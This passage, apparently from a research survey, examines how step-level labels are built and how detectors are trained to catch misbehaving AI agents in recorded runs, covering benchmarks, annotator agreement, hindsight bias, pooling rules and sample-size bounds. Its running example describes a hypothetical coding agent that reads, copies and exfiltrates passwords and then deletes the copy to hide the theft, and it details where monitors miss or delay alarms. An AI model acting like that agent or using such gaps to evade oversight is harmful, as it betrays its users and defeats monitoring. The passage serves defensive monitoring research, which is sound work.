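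Gu and colleagues use one language model to propose the landmarks and another to verify them. To test the labels, they compared the share of bad runs that each of 14 detectors flagged at any step with the share it flagged no later than the last preventable step. If the labels put that step too early, good detectors would seem to react too late, and the second share would be well below the first. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the gap was at most 2.3 percentage points.

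That is decent evidence that the last preventable step isn't marked too early, but the test can't detect whether it is marked too late. If every label pointed to the final step of the run, the two rates would be identical even though the labels would be useless. The test also doesn't check the signal or the boundary, and the "ask" and "stop" targets depend on both.

### What the agreement figures measure

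StepShield reports annotator agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, and HINTBench reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54 (a version for more than two annotators). The two groups did different tasks, so the gap doesn't show that StepShield's annotators agreed far more often.

| Dataset | What annotators had to agree on | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StepShield, Felicia and colleagues | Which step is the first divergence | – | 0.82 |
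| HINTBench, Wang and colleagues | Whether to accept a candidate trajectory | 80.8% | 0.54 |
| ASSE-Security, Lin and colleagues | Whether the run has a hazard step at all | – | 0.84 |
| ASSE-Security, Lin and colleagues | Which step is the first hazard | 79.6% | – |

The formula for kappa is:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. HINTBench's annotators had two options and chose "accept" most of the time, so they would have agreed on about 58% of candidates by chance. Their raw agreement of 80.8% therefore gives a kappa of 0.54. A StepShield annotator chooses among roughly ten possible steps. If chance agreement there is about 10%, a kappa of 0.82 corresponds to raw agreement of about 84%, so the two groups may have agreed almost equally often.

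On the same assumption, StepShield's annotators chose different steps in about one in six runs. The kappa shows that people who share a definition and a background in security engineering usually pick the same step. All four annotators also wrote the paper, a limitation Felicia and colleagues acknowledge, so this result may not hold for people outside the project. The kappa also doesn't measure how many steps apart the annotators were when they disagreed. No agreement figure can show that "first divergence" is the right thing to label, because annotators using the DreamGuard definition could agree just as well on a different step.

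A planted violation is probably also easier to locate than a natural one, since the model that wrote it was told to change its behaviour at a particular point. But if the agreement figure comes from the sample in the appendix, it includes every run on which the second model disagreed with the prompt. Those runs are likely to be the hard ones, so agreement across the whole dataset could be higher.

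Lin and colleagues report that their two reviewers chose exactly the same step in 88.1% of AgentDojo runs, 84.9% of Agent Security Bench runs and 79.6% of ASSE-Security runs. Counting answers one step apart as agreement raises these figures to 95.1%, 92.3% and 89.6%. In about one in ten ASSE-Security runs, the reviewers chose steps at least two apart or disagreed about whether there was a hazard step. The kappa of 0.84 for that benchmark measures agreement only on whether a hazard step exists, not on when it occurs.

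The closest HINTBench comes to measuring agreement on steps is a human test. Three people who were trained on the guidelines but not shown the labels located the risky steps with an F1 of 89.6 out of 100. This fell to 73.2 when they also had to name the exact subtype from a set of twelve. An answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the labelled step. In the migration run, an answer of step 7 would match any label from step 4 to step 10, which includes every onset in the table of schemes.

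### Labelling with hindsight

If a coding agent steals something at step 9 of a run, an annotator who has read that step can recognise that the theft began at step 4. A detector at step 4 has only the record of the agent reading a configuration file while preparing a database migration. Agents also read credentials in runs without theft, as some did in MonitoringBenchHonest.

Suppose 50 runs contain a step like step 4, and their records up to that point are alike in every relevant way. In five of them, the agent goes on to steal the passwords. An annotator who knows the outcomes marks the reading step as the onset in those five and leaves the other 45 unmarked. A detector that flags all 50 raises 45 false alarms, and one that flags none misses five onsets. More training can't teach a detector to separate the two groups, because they differ only in what happens later. An annotator limited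 to the prefix would treat all 50 the same way, either letting the agent continue or having it ask the user.

The most direct way to keep an action's result from influencing its label is to show the annotator only the detector's input. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, do this for a detector that chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. Two language models independently label each step from the user's task, any stored preferences, the application, the record so far and the proposed action. Chen and colleagues settled disagreements and audited the whole test set, on which they report 92% human agreement. They also write that each label reflects what the action did on a live system. But the annotators' input contains the results of earlier actions only, so the label on an action can't depend on its own result.

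When labels depend on the user's preferences, the same action can have different labels for different people. Step 8 of the migration run would get the label "execute" for a user who has approved routine database changes in advance, but "ask" for one who wants to confirm anything irreversible.

Gu and colleagues use hindsight to propose labels and then try to remove its effects. The labelling model reads the complete trajectory, but the verifying model receives only the prefix and the proposed label, without the run's overall verdict or the first model's reasoning. The verifying model can accept, revise or reject the label. An automatic check then confirms that every quotation used as evidence appears in the prefix and that the label does not refer to later events.

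This removes labels that only later steps could justify, but the 50 runs are still labelled inconsistently. Under the StepSafe rules, every step of a safe run has the target "continue". The 45 harmless runs therefore keep "continue" at the reading step however suspicious it looked, while the five thefts can have "ask" there if the verifier accepts it. The signal's definition limits this inconsistency because it requires concrete evidence of preparation, which many reading steps would lack.

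The paired runs have no such imbalance because both have the target "continue" on every step they share. This requires the first visible sign and the violation to fall on the same step, so the pairs contain no examples of an early warning. StepGuard similarly uses shared prefixes, where the same history leads to a safe action in one version and an unsafe action in another, so a detector has to judge the action to get both right.

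The other schemes offer less protection against hindsight. Lin and colleagues let their reviewers use an action's consequences to locate the first hazard. This probably does little harm in clear cases, such as sending passwords to an outside address, which anyone can recognise as dangerous without reading on. Xiong and colleagues define their labels by what the prefix contains, but GPT-5.5 both produces the labels and summarises how each run continued. Unless these tasks are run separately, the outcome is in the model's context when it labels the prefix.

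StepShield forbids the detectors under test from looking ahead, but the position of the violation comes from the prompt. Felicia and colleagues checked whether people can find that position without hindsight. Three security engineers, who did not have the labels, read 100 rogue runs one step at a time and flagged the first step they found suspicious. In 92% of the runs they flagged, their consensus fell on the labelled step or up to three steps after it. Most of the labels therefore mark something a reader can notice at that step or soon after. The sample contained no clean runs, though, so the result doesn't show how often the engineers would have flagged harmless steps.

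HINTBench's annotators read the full trajectory before marking anything. This suits the benchmark's main task, in which the detector also reads a completed run. Wang and colleagues tested models on runs cut off just after the first risky action as well. The models did considerably worse on these, perhaps partly because some of those actions look risky only after seeing the later steps.

Labelling steps in hindsight is useful in an investigation. A company that wants to know how its passwords leaked needs to know about step 4, whether or not anyone could have recognised the problem at the time. But the same label is a poor basis for training or scoring a detector that has to decide at step 4, because it may depend on later steps the detector hasn't seen.

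### Harm that no single step carries

Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each operation can look routine, but together they expose a confidential document. The last step in this example resembles a leak, but in other cases no single step does.

Suppose a company asks an agent to publish two files. At step 3 the agent posts a list of salaries by employee number. At step 10 it posts a staff directory with names and employee numbers. Assume either file would be harmless alone. Anyone with both can look up what each employee earns.

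One answer is to label the step that completes the harm, step 10. This comes closest to the DreamGuard definition, although the guidelines require a step that crosses the safety boundary "independently", and step 10 does so only because of step 3. The label is practical because blocking step 10 prevents the harm, and the prefix at that point contains all the evidence. But the label depends on the order of events. If the agent had posted the directory first, the salary list would be the unsafe step. A detector that reads the full prefix can cope with this, but one that reads only recent steps can't. The language-model detector in StepShield's main experiments looks back five steps, so at step 10 it would have no record of the salary list. The label also leaves step 3 unmarked, although leaving out the employee numbers there was the easiest fix.

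Labelling both steps shows an investigator the whole chain, but it also marks posting a salary list as misbehaviour, even though the same action is harmless in every run that never publishes the directory. A detector trained on such labels will learn to raise false alarms, for the reason the 50 password runs illustrate. HINTBench allows several risky steps in one run, but each needs its own failure, so step 3 doesn't qualify because it passes all five questions. Step 10 might count as a procedural failure if the agent should have checked what was already public.

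A softer version spreads the label over the steps leading up to the harm. Lin and colleagues do this in one of DreamGuard's training targets. If the first hazard is at step *h*, the target for a step *t* that comes one to three steps earlier is:

*y*ₜ = exp(−(*h* − *t* − 1) / 1.5)

In the migration run, the hazard is at step 9, so the target is 1 for step 8, 0.51 for step 7 and 0.26 for step 6. Step 8, the migration the user asked for, has the same target as the theft. Step 4, where the agent read the passwords, has a target of 0 because it is too far before the hazard. The targets make sense as a forecast of how soon harm will come, but they don't measure how much each step contributed to it.

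Labelling the prefix avoids blaming a particular action. After step 3 of the publishing run, with the directory still to come, the prefix is potentially unsafe under the JANUS scheme. Xiong and colleagues give an example where this works well. An agent sets up a 3D graphics tool that depends on a particular version of a graphics driver. Later, for an unrelated task, it plans to install a newer driver that would break the tool. The original setup contributed to the problem, but nobody would call it misbehaviour. Labelling the prefix just before the update records the danger without marking the setup as wrong. However, the label doesn't show which action to block. In the publishing run, every prefix from step 3 to step 9 could have the same label, and an alarm at any of those points would seem equally good.

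The remaining option is to label only the trajectory. That label is correct whatever order the agent posts the files in, and annotators don't have to invent a starting point for the misbehaviour. But as in the migration run, the timing of an alarm doesn't affect its score.

Labelling the completing step seems to have the smallest drawbacks for a detector that can block actions, if the detector can read the whole prefix. A dataset can also record the contributing steps in a separate field for investigators, as long as nobody counts those steps as misses when the detector lets them through.

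### Runs whose onset nobody can locate

Some runs are clearly bad, but annotators can't justify choosing any particular step as the onset. Lin and colleagues keep the trajectory-level label for these runs and exclude them from their timing measures. Gu and colleagues do the same when the labelling model can't support a run's published verdict. Their analysis of how early a detector intervenes also leaves out runs where the harm occurs at the agent's first action, because there is no earlier action to compare it with.

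Researchers who generate the runs can remove difficult cases before the dataset exists. Zheng and colleagues discard any plan without a unique unsafe anchor and sample another. Felicia and colleagues regenerate trajectories that fail review. Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge 1,147 candidates, and all three accepted 685. The benchmark excludes the 131 that all three rejected and the 331 on which they disagreed.

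Each of these decisions is reasonable, because a guessed onset would add noise. Together, they favour runs with a sharp break between good and bad behaviour, and are most likely to exclude runs where harm builds up over many steps. Timing results therefore describe the cases where the right moment to intervene was easiest to identify.

Suppose a test set has 100 bad runs, and annotators can locate the onset in 80 of them. A detector intervenes in time in 72 of the 80, and the researchers report 90%. Nobody can tell whether it was in time in the other 20. The true figure for all 100 runs could be anywhere from 72%, if the detector was late or silent in all 20, to 92%, if it was in time in all of them, so the reported 90% is close to the top of the range. Publishing the number of excluded runs would let readers work out this range.

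Researchers could also keep more of these runs by recording a range of steps instead of a single one. If one reviewer of the migration run chooses step 7 and another chooses step 9, the dataset can store both, and researchers can measure the detector's delay from each.

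## Training a detector when only whole trajectories are labelled

MALT, ATBench and many similar datasets have one verdict per run and no step labels. Training a detector to classify whole runs on such data is straightforward. It is harder to train one that can pick out a bad step, such as step 9 of the migration run, because the training method has to assume how a run's verdict relates to its steps.

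### Classifying the whole record

*BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors to judge whole runs of agents that operate a computer. Its pipeline extracted 32 attack methods and 28 risk categories from 110 papers, turned them into 7,308 tasks, and recorded an agent attempting them. An annotation module read each complete run and labelled it safe or unsafe, with a risk category and a short rationale. The pipeline kept runs in which the agent refused or stopped partway, so the detector could learn from both safe and unsafe outcomes of similar threats.

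The detector's input is one long text containing the user's request, the agent's actions, the tool results, the changes to the environment and the final response. Training minimises the average loss over *n* runs:

(1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*G*(φ(*x*ᵢ)), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is a run, φ converts it to text, *G* is the detector, *y*ᵢ is the safe or unsafe label, and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The migration run has twelve steps but contributes only one term to this sum. Training adjusts the detector until it classifies the whole text as unsafe. The loss does not favour the outgoing request at step 9 over any other text that happens to be more common in unsafe runs. The rationales pointed to the commands and file changes behind each verdict, but Feng and colleagues trained only on the safe or unsafe label and kept the rest as metadata.

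Training raised the recall of Qwen3-Guard-8B, an existing safety classifier, from 1% to 91% and its accuracy from 26% to 84% on recorded runs of an agent powered by GPT-5.5. About three-quarters of the runs were unsafe, so the final accuracy is only 10 points above the 74% that a detector would score by flagging everything. The published accuracy, recall and F1 are consistent with a test set of 195 unsafe and 68 safe runs, with false alarms on 26 of the safe ones. That is a false-positive rate of 38%, which would be unworkable where most runs are safe.

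Such a detector can give only indirect evidence about individual steps. Feng and colleagues suggest using it to monitor an interaction history, which would mean scoring the run so far after each step. However, the detector was trained on finished runs, so partial runs are unfamiliar inputs. If the score jumped between steps 8 and 9 of the migration run, that would show only that the text began to resemble an unsafe run at step 9. The harmful action may have come earlier or later. The detectors also did worse than usual on data exfiltration, the category that includes the migration run, because, according to the paper, these cases often depend on subtle connections between steps.

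### Copying the verdict to every step

A simple way to train a detector that scores steps is to give each step the label of its run. If a run is bad whenever any of its steps is bad, every label copied from a benign run is correct, so errors occur only in bad runs. Suppose steps 4, 7, 9 and 10 of the migration run are bad. This method labels all twelve steps bad, and eight of those labels are wrong. In a 100-step run with four bad steps, 96 would be wrong.

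A detector can still learn from labels copied from whole runs to their steps. If it outputs probabilities, its best score for each kind of step is the share of such steps that come from bad runs. For example, a dataset might have one benign run for every bad one, with 12 steps in each run and four bad steps in each bad run. Each pair of runs then has 20 harmless steps, of which 8 are labelled "bad". If harmless steps look the same in both runs, they all score 0.4. The four bad steps occur only in the bad run and score 1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly from the harmless steps, despite the wrong labels. With nine bad runs for every benign one, however, 72 of 84 harmless steps are labelled "bad", so harmless steps score 0.86 and the same threshold flags every step.

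A more serious problem is that some harmless steps may be correlated with misbehaviour. If database migrations are more common in the bad runs than in the benign ones, the detector learns to give a high score to running a migration script. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix this, because the script is a good predictor of the copied label.

The labels mean something different if the detector reads prefixes. Every prefix from step 4 onward includes the agent reading the password file, so "bad" is the correct label. For the prefixes ending at steps 1, 2 and 3, "bad" is wrong as a description but correct as a forecast. A prefix detector trained on these labels estimates the chance that the run will be judged bad. That estimate is useful as a warning but not for choosing which action to block. At step 11, the detector should give a high score to a harmless comparison of row counts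 because the theft is already in the history.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares label copying on robots with a method that concentrates on the most suspicious moment of each run. The detectors read the internal representations of models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and each run in the training data had a single label, success or failure. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. The second method scored 84% on one robot model and 89% on another, which was 19.4 and 18.6 points higher than label copying and puts label copying at about 65% and 70%.

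SAFE-MLP, an earlier detector that also copies labels but gives later time steps more weight, did much better than the cruder form of copying, reaching about 80% and 84% on the same tasks. Its design differs in other ways too, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement. The weighting does suit robots, because a failure such as dropping a dish still affects the later steps. In the migration run, however, it would give the most weight to steps 11 and 12, which are harmless or nearly so.

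### Letting the training find the bad step

Multiple-instance learning is a family of methods for data in which items come in groups and only the group has a label. Here the group is a run and the items are its steps. If *y*ₜ is 1 for a bad step and 0 otherwise, the standard assumption is that a run is bad if and only if at least one step is:

*Y* = max(*y*₁, …, *y*_T)

The detector gives each step a score *p*ₜ between 0 and 1. A pooling rule combines the scores into a run score *P*, and the loss compares *P* with the run's label. After training, the developer can discard the pooling rule and keep the step scores. (Researchers also pool scores when they test a finished detector on whole runs, but that is a separate choice.)

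Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, describe several pooling rules:

- Maximum: *P* = max(*p*₁, …, *p*_T)
- Average: *P* = (1/*T*) Σₜ *p*ₜ
- Attention: *P* = *g*(Σₜ *a*ₜ*z*ₜ), with *a*ₜ = exp(*u*ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ)
- Softmax-weighted sum: *P* = Σₜ *w*ₜ*p*ₜ, with *w*ₜ = exp(*p*ₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(*p*ⱼ/α)

In attention pooling, *z*ₜ is the network's internal representation of step *t*, *u*ₜ is a learned relevance score, and *g* is a classifier applied to the weighted mixture. The paper proposes the softmax-weighted sum, whose weights come from the step scores themselves. The temperature α controls how concentrated the weights are. A very small α gives nearly the maximum step score, and a very large α gives nearly the average.

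The choice of rule determines which steps' scores training changes. The table below shows invented scores from a half-trained detector on the migration run. The last three columns show each step's share of the gradient, which is how much *P* changes per unit change in that step's score. For the softmax-weighted sum, α is 0.2 and the weights are held fixed.

| Step | Score | Maximum | Average | Softmax-weighted |
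| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, reads credentials | 0.3 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| 7, copies them | 0.5 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.140 |
| 9, sends them out | 0.8 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.626 |
| 10, deletes the copy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.031 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.019 |
| Run score *P* | | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

With maximum pooling, only step 9 gets a gradient, so the detector learns nothing from steps 4 and 7. With average pooling, every step gets the same gradient, and the run score can reach 1 only if all twelve step scores do, so the method is close to copying the run's label to every step. The softmax-weighted sum gives most of the gradient to step 9 and some to step 7.

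Attention pooling has no column because its gradient depends on *a*ₜ, which the network learns separately from any judgement that a step is bad. The weights add up to 1 even in benign runs, so some step always gets a relatively high weight, and a high weight doesn't by itself show that the step is bad.

Early in training the scores are close to arbitrary, and maximum pooling may pick step 2, where the agent reads the migration guide. Training then wrongly raises that step's score, but lowers it again if reading a guide has the highest score in a benign run. After many runs, the steps that still have high scores are those that occur in bad runs but rarely in benign ones.

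A harmless action that occurs only in bad runs never gets this correction. Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the true step labels are the unique minimum of the expected loss. Their proof requires that, for any set of harmless steps, the chance of appearing in a bad run divided by the chance of appearing in a benign run stays below a fixed limit. The two spellings of a command argument in MonitoringBenchHonest would have broken this condition, since one harmless spelling occurred only in the harmful runs. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training on a finite dataset will find the minimum.

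### A detector that waits until the end

Jia and colleagues' experiments use prefixes of mathematical solutions as items. After an error, it is often unclear whether a later step that builds on it counts as correct, so they label a prefix as wrong if it contains any error. But the last prefix is the whole solution, so its label always equals the verdict on the whole solution. A detector can therefore fit every training label by scoring all earlier prefixes near zero and giving its answer at the end.

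This happened with maximum pooling. On solutions that contained errors, the average score stayed near zero at every early position and rose sharply at the last step. During training, the detector's ability to find errors improved at first and then collapsed. A migration detector with this fault could be excellent at judging complete runs but would raise its alarm only after step 12, when the credentials were already gone.

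The softmax-weighted sum discourages this because earlier prefixes always keep some weight. For a 12-step bad run with a score of 1 at the last step and 0 everywhere else, α = 1 gives a run score of only 0.20, which the loss penalises heavily. With α = 0.2 the run score is 0.93 and the penalty is small. Raising the temperature α therefore discourages this pattern more strongly, but it also moves the rule towards averaging and puts more blame on harmless prefixes of bad runs. The paper's test results reflect this trade-off, as raising α lowered performance on easy problems with few errors and improved it on hard problems with many.

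### How close this comes to step labels

To measure how much worse a detector performs without step labels, Jia and colleagues started with PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the first error in tens of thousands of solutions to mathematics problems. They selected 30,000 solutions, half of them with an error, labelled each only for whether it contained an error, and discarded the error positions. They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter language model on these labels with different pooling rules. For comparison, they also trained it on the original positions, marking every step before the first error as correct and that step and all later ones as incorrect.

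The models were tested on finding the first error in each new solution or reporting that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The softmax-weighted sum with α = 0.2 averaged 64.3 out of 100 over four sets of problems. It scored higher than average pooling, attention pooling and two other forms of pooling, and Jia and colleagues say it closely matched the model trained on step labels.

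Nearly two of those points came from treating the weights in the softmax-weighted sum as constants during each update, which raised the average from 62.5 to 64.3. This stops the gradient from favouring steps that already score highly, which it ordinarily does because the weights depend on the scores and the gradient passes through them too. With the invented scores for the migration run, the full gradient would strongly raise the score of step 9 but lower that of step 4, even though the run and step 4 are both bad. An early wrong guess can reinforce itself in the same way when the full gradient is used.

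The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The run labels were derived from the human step labels, so the assumption that a solution is wrong exactly when some step is wrong was guaranteed to hold. The figure of 64.3 also came from the best of several temperatures, and choosing the temperature that best locates errors requires some data with step labels. The gap was clearer in a second experiment, on about 67,000 reasoning records from 14 subjects including law and chemistry, where the detector scored 46.0 without step labels and 49.5 with them. Both detectors reported an error in roughly two-thirds of the records that had none.

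These are also reasoning errors, not misbehaviour. A reader can usually check a line of algebra against the lines above it, but judging whether an agent may open a password file requires knowing what the user allowed. The errors were also unintentional, and nobody had tried to make them look normal.

### When the assumption fails

Multiple-instance learning assumes that every run labelled bad contains at least one bad step and that every run labelled benign contains none. The first assumption fails when harm is spread over several individually harmless steps. It also fails when runs are labelled by the agent's instructions and the agent refused an instruction to sabotage the task. In both cases, training with maximum pooling raises the score of whichever harmless step the detector already scores highest.

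Unnoticed misbehaviour in a run labelled benign is arguably more damaging. Training lowers the score of the highest-scoring step in every benign run. In a run with unnoticed misbehaviour, a good detector scores the misbehaviour highest, so training teaches it to score that misbehaviour lower. This can happen with the presumed-benign runs in MALT and with runs labelled from their end state.

Jia and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing up to 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones that kept the label "correct". The average score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This suggests that training can tolerate scattered labelling mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that training can tolerate mislabelled runs that resemble one another, as those in MALT probably do.

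Trajectory labels can also hide mistakes that the agent later fixes. An agent may delete the wrong file, notice, and restore it from a backup. If the annotator calls the run safe because no damage remained, the run is labelled benign even though it contains a bad step. For mathematical reasoning, Jia and colleagues suggest removing retracted lines and judging only the argument that remains. This wouldn't work for many agent actions, such as sending passwords, because they can't be undone.

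### Robots, activations and failed agent runs

The method that Park and colleagues used on robots is close to maximum pooling. It pairs a failed run with a successful one and applies this loss, where *s*ₜ is the score at time *t* and *m* is a margin:

max(0, *m* − max *s*ₜ(failed) + max *s*ₜ(successful))

The first loss raises the failed run's peak score and lowers the successful run's until they are at least *m* apart. A second loss treats the sharpest rise in the failed run's score as the start of the failure and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The first loss alone gave balanced accuracies of 82.5% and 85.6% for the two robot models, and adding the second raised them to 84.3% and 88.8%.

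The sharpest rise came, on average, 42% of the way through failed runs for one model and 47% for the other. A language model given the videos placed the start of the failure at 40% and 48%. These averages are close, but the two methods could still disagree on many individual runs. Even so, this detector clearly responded before the end of the run, although it relied on maxima and read prefixes. One possible reason is that its memory covered only the 16 most recent windows of movement, so the last prefix did not contain the whole run.

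The first loss should carry over to software agents more easily than the second. A robot that has lost its grip usually does not recover, but an agent can steal a password and go straight back to useful work. In the migration run, the second loss would train the detector to score the row-count check at step 11 higher than the early steps.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, pooled over much smaller units, individual tokens. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful. Each example had only one label for what was often a very long series of tokens. Across seven models and four kinds of training data, the average AUROC was 92.5% for probes with maximum pooling, 91.3% for those with average pooling, and 72.0% for those that read only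 the last token. Taking the maximum over the tokens so far gives a running score that is much steadier than one based on a single token at a time.

Maximum and average pooling attribute a detector's output to very different items, but they performed almost equally well here, probably because the test covered only the classification of the whole answer. A detector can classify the answer correctly while attributing the result to hundreds of harmless tokens, so a good AUROC on whole runs is weak evidence that the step scores are meaningful.

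Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a method could locate the error in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* Their method, SOAP, looks for the decisive error in a failed agent run, which is the earliest step that introduced the mistake responsible for the failure. It uses a collection of other failed runs with no step labels. A language model turns every step into a vector, and a standard matrix decomposition finds the main directions in which these vectors vary. Most steps are ordinary, even in failed runs, so these directions mostly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP gives a high error score to a step that projects weakly onto a selected band of these directions.

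Scores of this kind tend to be highest after the step that caused the failure. In one test run, an agent wrote code that looped over an empty search result, and the code crashed at the next step. The crash scored higher than the faulty code. SOAP therefore passes part of each step's score back to the earlier steps it drew on, which it estimates from the language model's attention. In this run, the faulty code scored higher after the correction.

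Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared SOAP with a probe trained directly on a small number of step labels. SOAP found the decisive step more often on all four sets of runs, by 3.7 to 17.1 percentage points with one language model and 9.2 to 21.7 with another. SOAP's settings were chosen using the same step labels, which makes the comparison fairer but means that SOAP did not work entirely without them. These labels covered about 25 runs in the largest set. A couple of dozen labelled runs may therefore be more useful for tuning a method like SOAP than for training a classifier from scratch. A probe trained on thousands of labelled runs could well do better than either method.

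The test sets are also small. One had 63 runs and another had 29. In the smaller set, a single run is worth 3.4 points, so the 3.7-point lead could be chance. SOAP's best accuracy on the four sets was 47.6%, so it picked the wrong step more often than the right one on every one of them. When random directions replaced those from the failed runs, it still reached 33.3% on the set where it had scored 47.6%, which suggests that much of its accuracy came from other parts of the method. SOAP also needs the later steps to assign blame to the earlier ones, so it is a tool for investigating finished runs.

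### Why longer runs can be much harder

No training method can recover information that the labels don't contain. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) proves how quickly information can disappear when the label depends only on how a process ends.

Consider two hypotheses about step *t* of an *H*-step process: the step was sound, or it contained an error. Everything after step *t* works the same way under both. The hypotheses lead to different distributions of the state right after the step, and Δ² measures the difference (as a chi-squared divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions). Each later step blurs the difference, because processes in different states can move to the same next state. If at most a fraction η of it survives each step, at most η^(*H*−*t*)Δ² is left at the end. Telling the hypotheses apart from outcomes alone then requires at least this many labelled runs:

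*n* ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(*H*−*t*)Δ²)

Here ε is the acceptable error, counted as the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss. The bound applies when the surviving difference is at most 1. With Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it gives these minimum numbers of runs:

| Steps remaining after the error | η = 0.9 | η = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 | 19 | 141 |
| 30 | 192 | about 360,000 |
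| 96 | about 200,000 | about 6 quadrillion |

An error at step 9 of a 12-step run has three steps after it, and one at step 4 has eight, so both are learnable. But an error at step 4 of a 100-step run has 96 steps after it. The same formula gives a "critical horizon", the greatest distance from the end at which a given number of runs can be enough. For a million runs and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 109 steps if η is 0.9 and 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of runs adds only about seven steps if η is 0.9 and two if η is 0.7. Emadi constructs a case in which a standard test needs no more runs than the formula's minimum, up to a constant factor, so the exponential growth isn't just a weakness of the proof.

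The theorem rests on three strong assumptions: the process has a summary state that contains everything relevant to what happens next, every step loses some information, and the final state determines the outcome. The third assumption fits a program that checks the database after step 12. Deleting the copied credentials at step 10 is an extreme case of losing information, since the folder then looks as it would have without the theft.

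It fits much less well when the annotator reads the whole run and one bad step makes the run bad. The relevant state then includes a permanent record that a violation has occurred. Later steps can make that record uninformative only by adding violations that would have made the run bad anyway. If each later step has a 1% chance of being bad, at least 99% of the difference can remain after each step. The minimum number of runs for an error with 96 steps after it drops from at least 200,000 to 22. For rare misbehaviour, how the annotator reaches the verdict therefore matters far more than the length of the run. A long run still contains more harmless steps that the detector could wrongly flag, but that is a separate problem, and benign runs help with it.

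The theorem also covers only the information that outcomes provide about one step position, so its bound does not rule out learning from pretraining or from other positions. A pretrained language model may already recognise stolen credentials, and training on a theft near the end of one run can help it recognise a similar theft near the start of another.

Where verdicts do come from end states, running the agent many times from the same point and comparing the outcomes has limited benefit. Emadi shows that if the outcomes of any two such runs have correlation ρ, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than 1/ρ independent runs, so a correlation of 0.1 caps the benefit at ten independent runs. Labelling some of the intermediate steps works better, because the detector can then learn about earlier steps from a label close to them. If every step loses information at the same rate,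 even spacing is best for the hardest step. But the required number of runs still grows exponentially with run length unless the number of labelled steps grows almost in proportion to that length.

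## Training a detector on labelled steps

Each labelled step in the migration run becomes its own training example, so the training method no longer has to infer which part of the run was bad. The input is the prefix plus the agent's next proposed action, and the target is the correct verdict on that action.

Gu and colleagues train StepSafe on examples of this kind. Each target response has a few dozen words of reasoning that cite evidence in the prefix, followed by a verdict of continue, ask or stop, and then fields such as the rule at stake and the likely harm. With landmarks at steps 4, 7 and 9, the migration run gives nine examples, three for each verdict. Steps 10 to 12 give none because the harm has already happened.

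### Why harmless steps swamp the training

A safe run of twelve steps gives twelve examples, all with the target "continue". If a dataset has nine such runs for every run like the migration, 111 of every 117 examples have that target, and a detector that always answers "continue" is right 95% of the time. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over examples, so the easy ones largely determine what the detector learns. Ambiguous steps make the bias towards "continue" worse. Suppose one in five actions of some kind is harmful and nothing in the prefix shows which. The detector's best estimate of the risk is 0.2 for each action, so if it picks the more likely verdict, it lets all of them through, including the harmful ones.

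Gu and colleagues measured the effect on whole trajectories, counting a trajectory as flagged if the detector intervened at any step. Their main score is Youden's J:

*J* = catch rate − false-positive rate

Both rates are shares of trajectories, and the paper multiplies *J* by 100. A detector that catches 80% of unsafe trajectories and flags 5% of safe ones has a *J* of 75. One that ignores its input scores 0 on average, whether it flags everything, nothing or a random half. *J* gives equal weight to the catch rate and the false-positive rate, which may not suit a company whose agents rarely misbehave.

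They trained the same 4-billion-parameter language model on four selections of labelled steps to imitate correct responses. In the table, "harms missed" is the share of unsafe runs in which the detector had not intervened by the last preventable step.

| Training examples | Number of steps | Harms missed | Safe runs unflagged | *J* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected key steps | 2,400 | 35.4% | 81.8% | 46.2 |
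| Every step, as separate examples | 22,000 | 67.1% | 86.3% | 24.5 |
| Every "ask" and "stop" step, some "continue" steps | 6,500 | 38.7% | 79.2% | 40.1 |
| Every step, one conversation per run | 22,000 | 31.5% | 70.7% | 44.6 |

Training on every step separately gave the worst result. Gu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, as 85% of the examples had the target "continue". Dropping most of those examples cut the miss rate from 67.1% to 38.7%. But imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because training on the key steps gave the best *J* even though 80% of their targets were also "continue". Training on the full 22,000 labels also worked far better when each run formed one long conversation. The choice of harmless steps and the layout of the examples therefore seem to matter too.

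### Class weights, and a detector with two outputs

The simplest remedy is to make errors on rare classes cost more. Suppose a step has probability *p* of being bad, given everything the detector can see, and each bad example counts *w* times in the loss. The ideal detector then outputs:

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With *w* = 4, a probability of 0.2 becomes a score of 0.5. A step with a higher probability still gets a higher score, so in the ideal case weighting changes which steps cross a fixed threshold but not their order or the AUROC. Weighting may also help a real model fit rare patterns it would otherwise miss.

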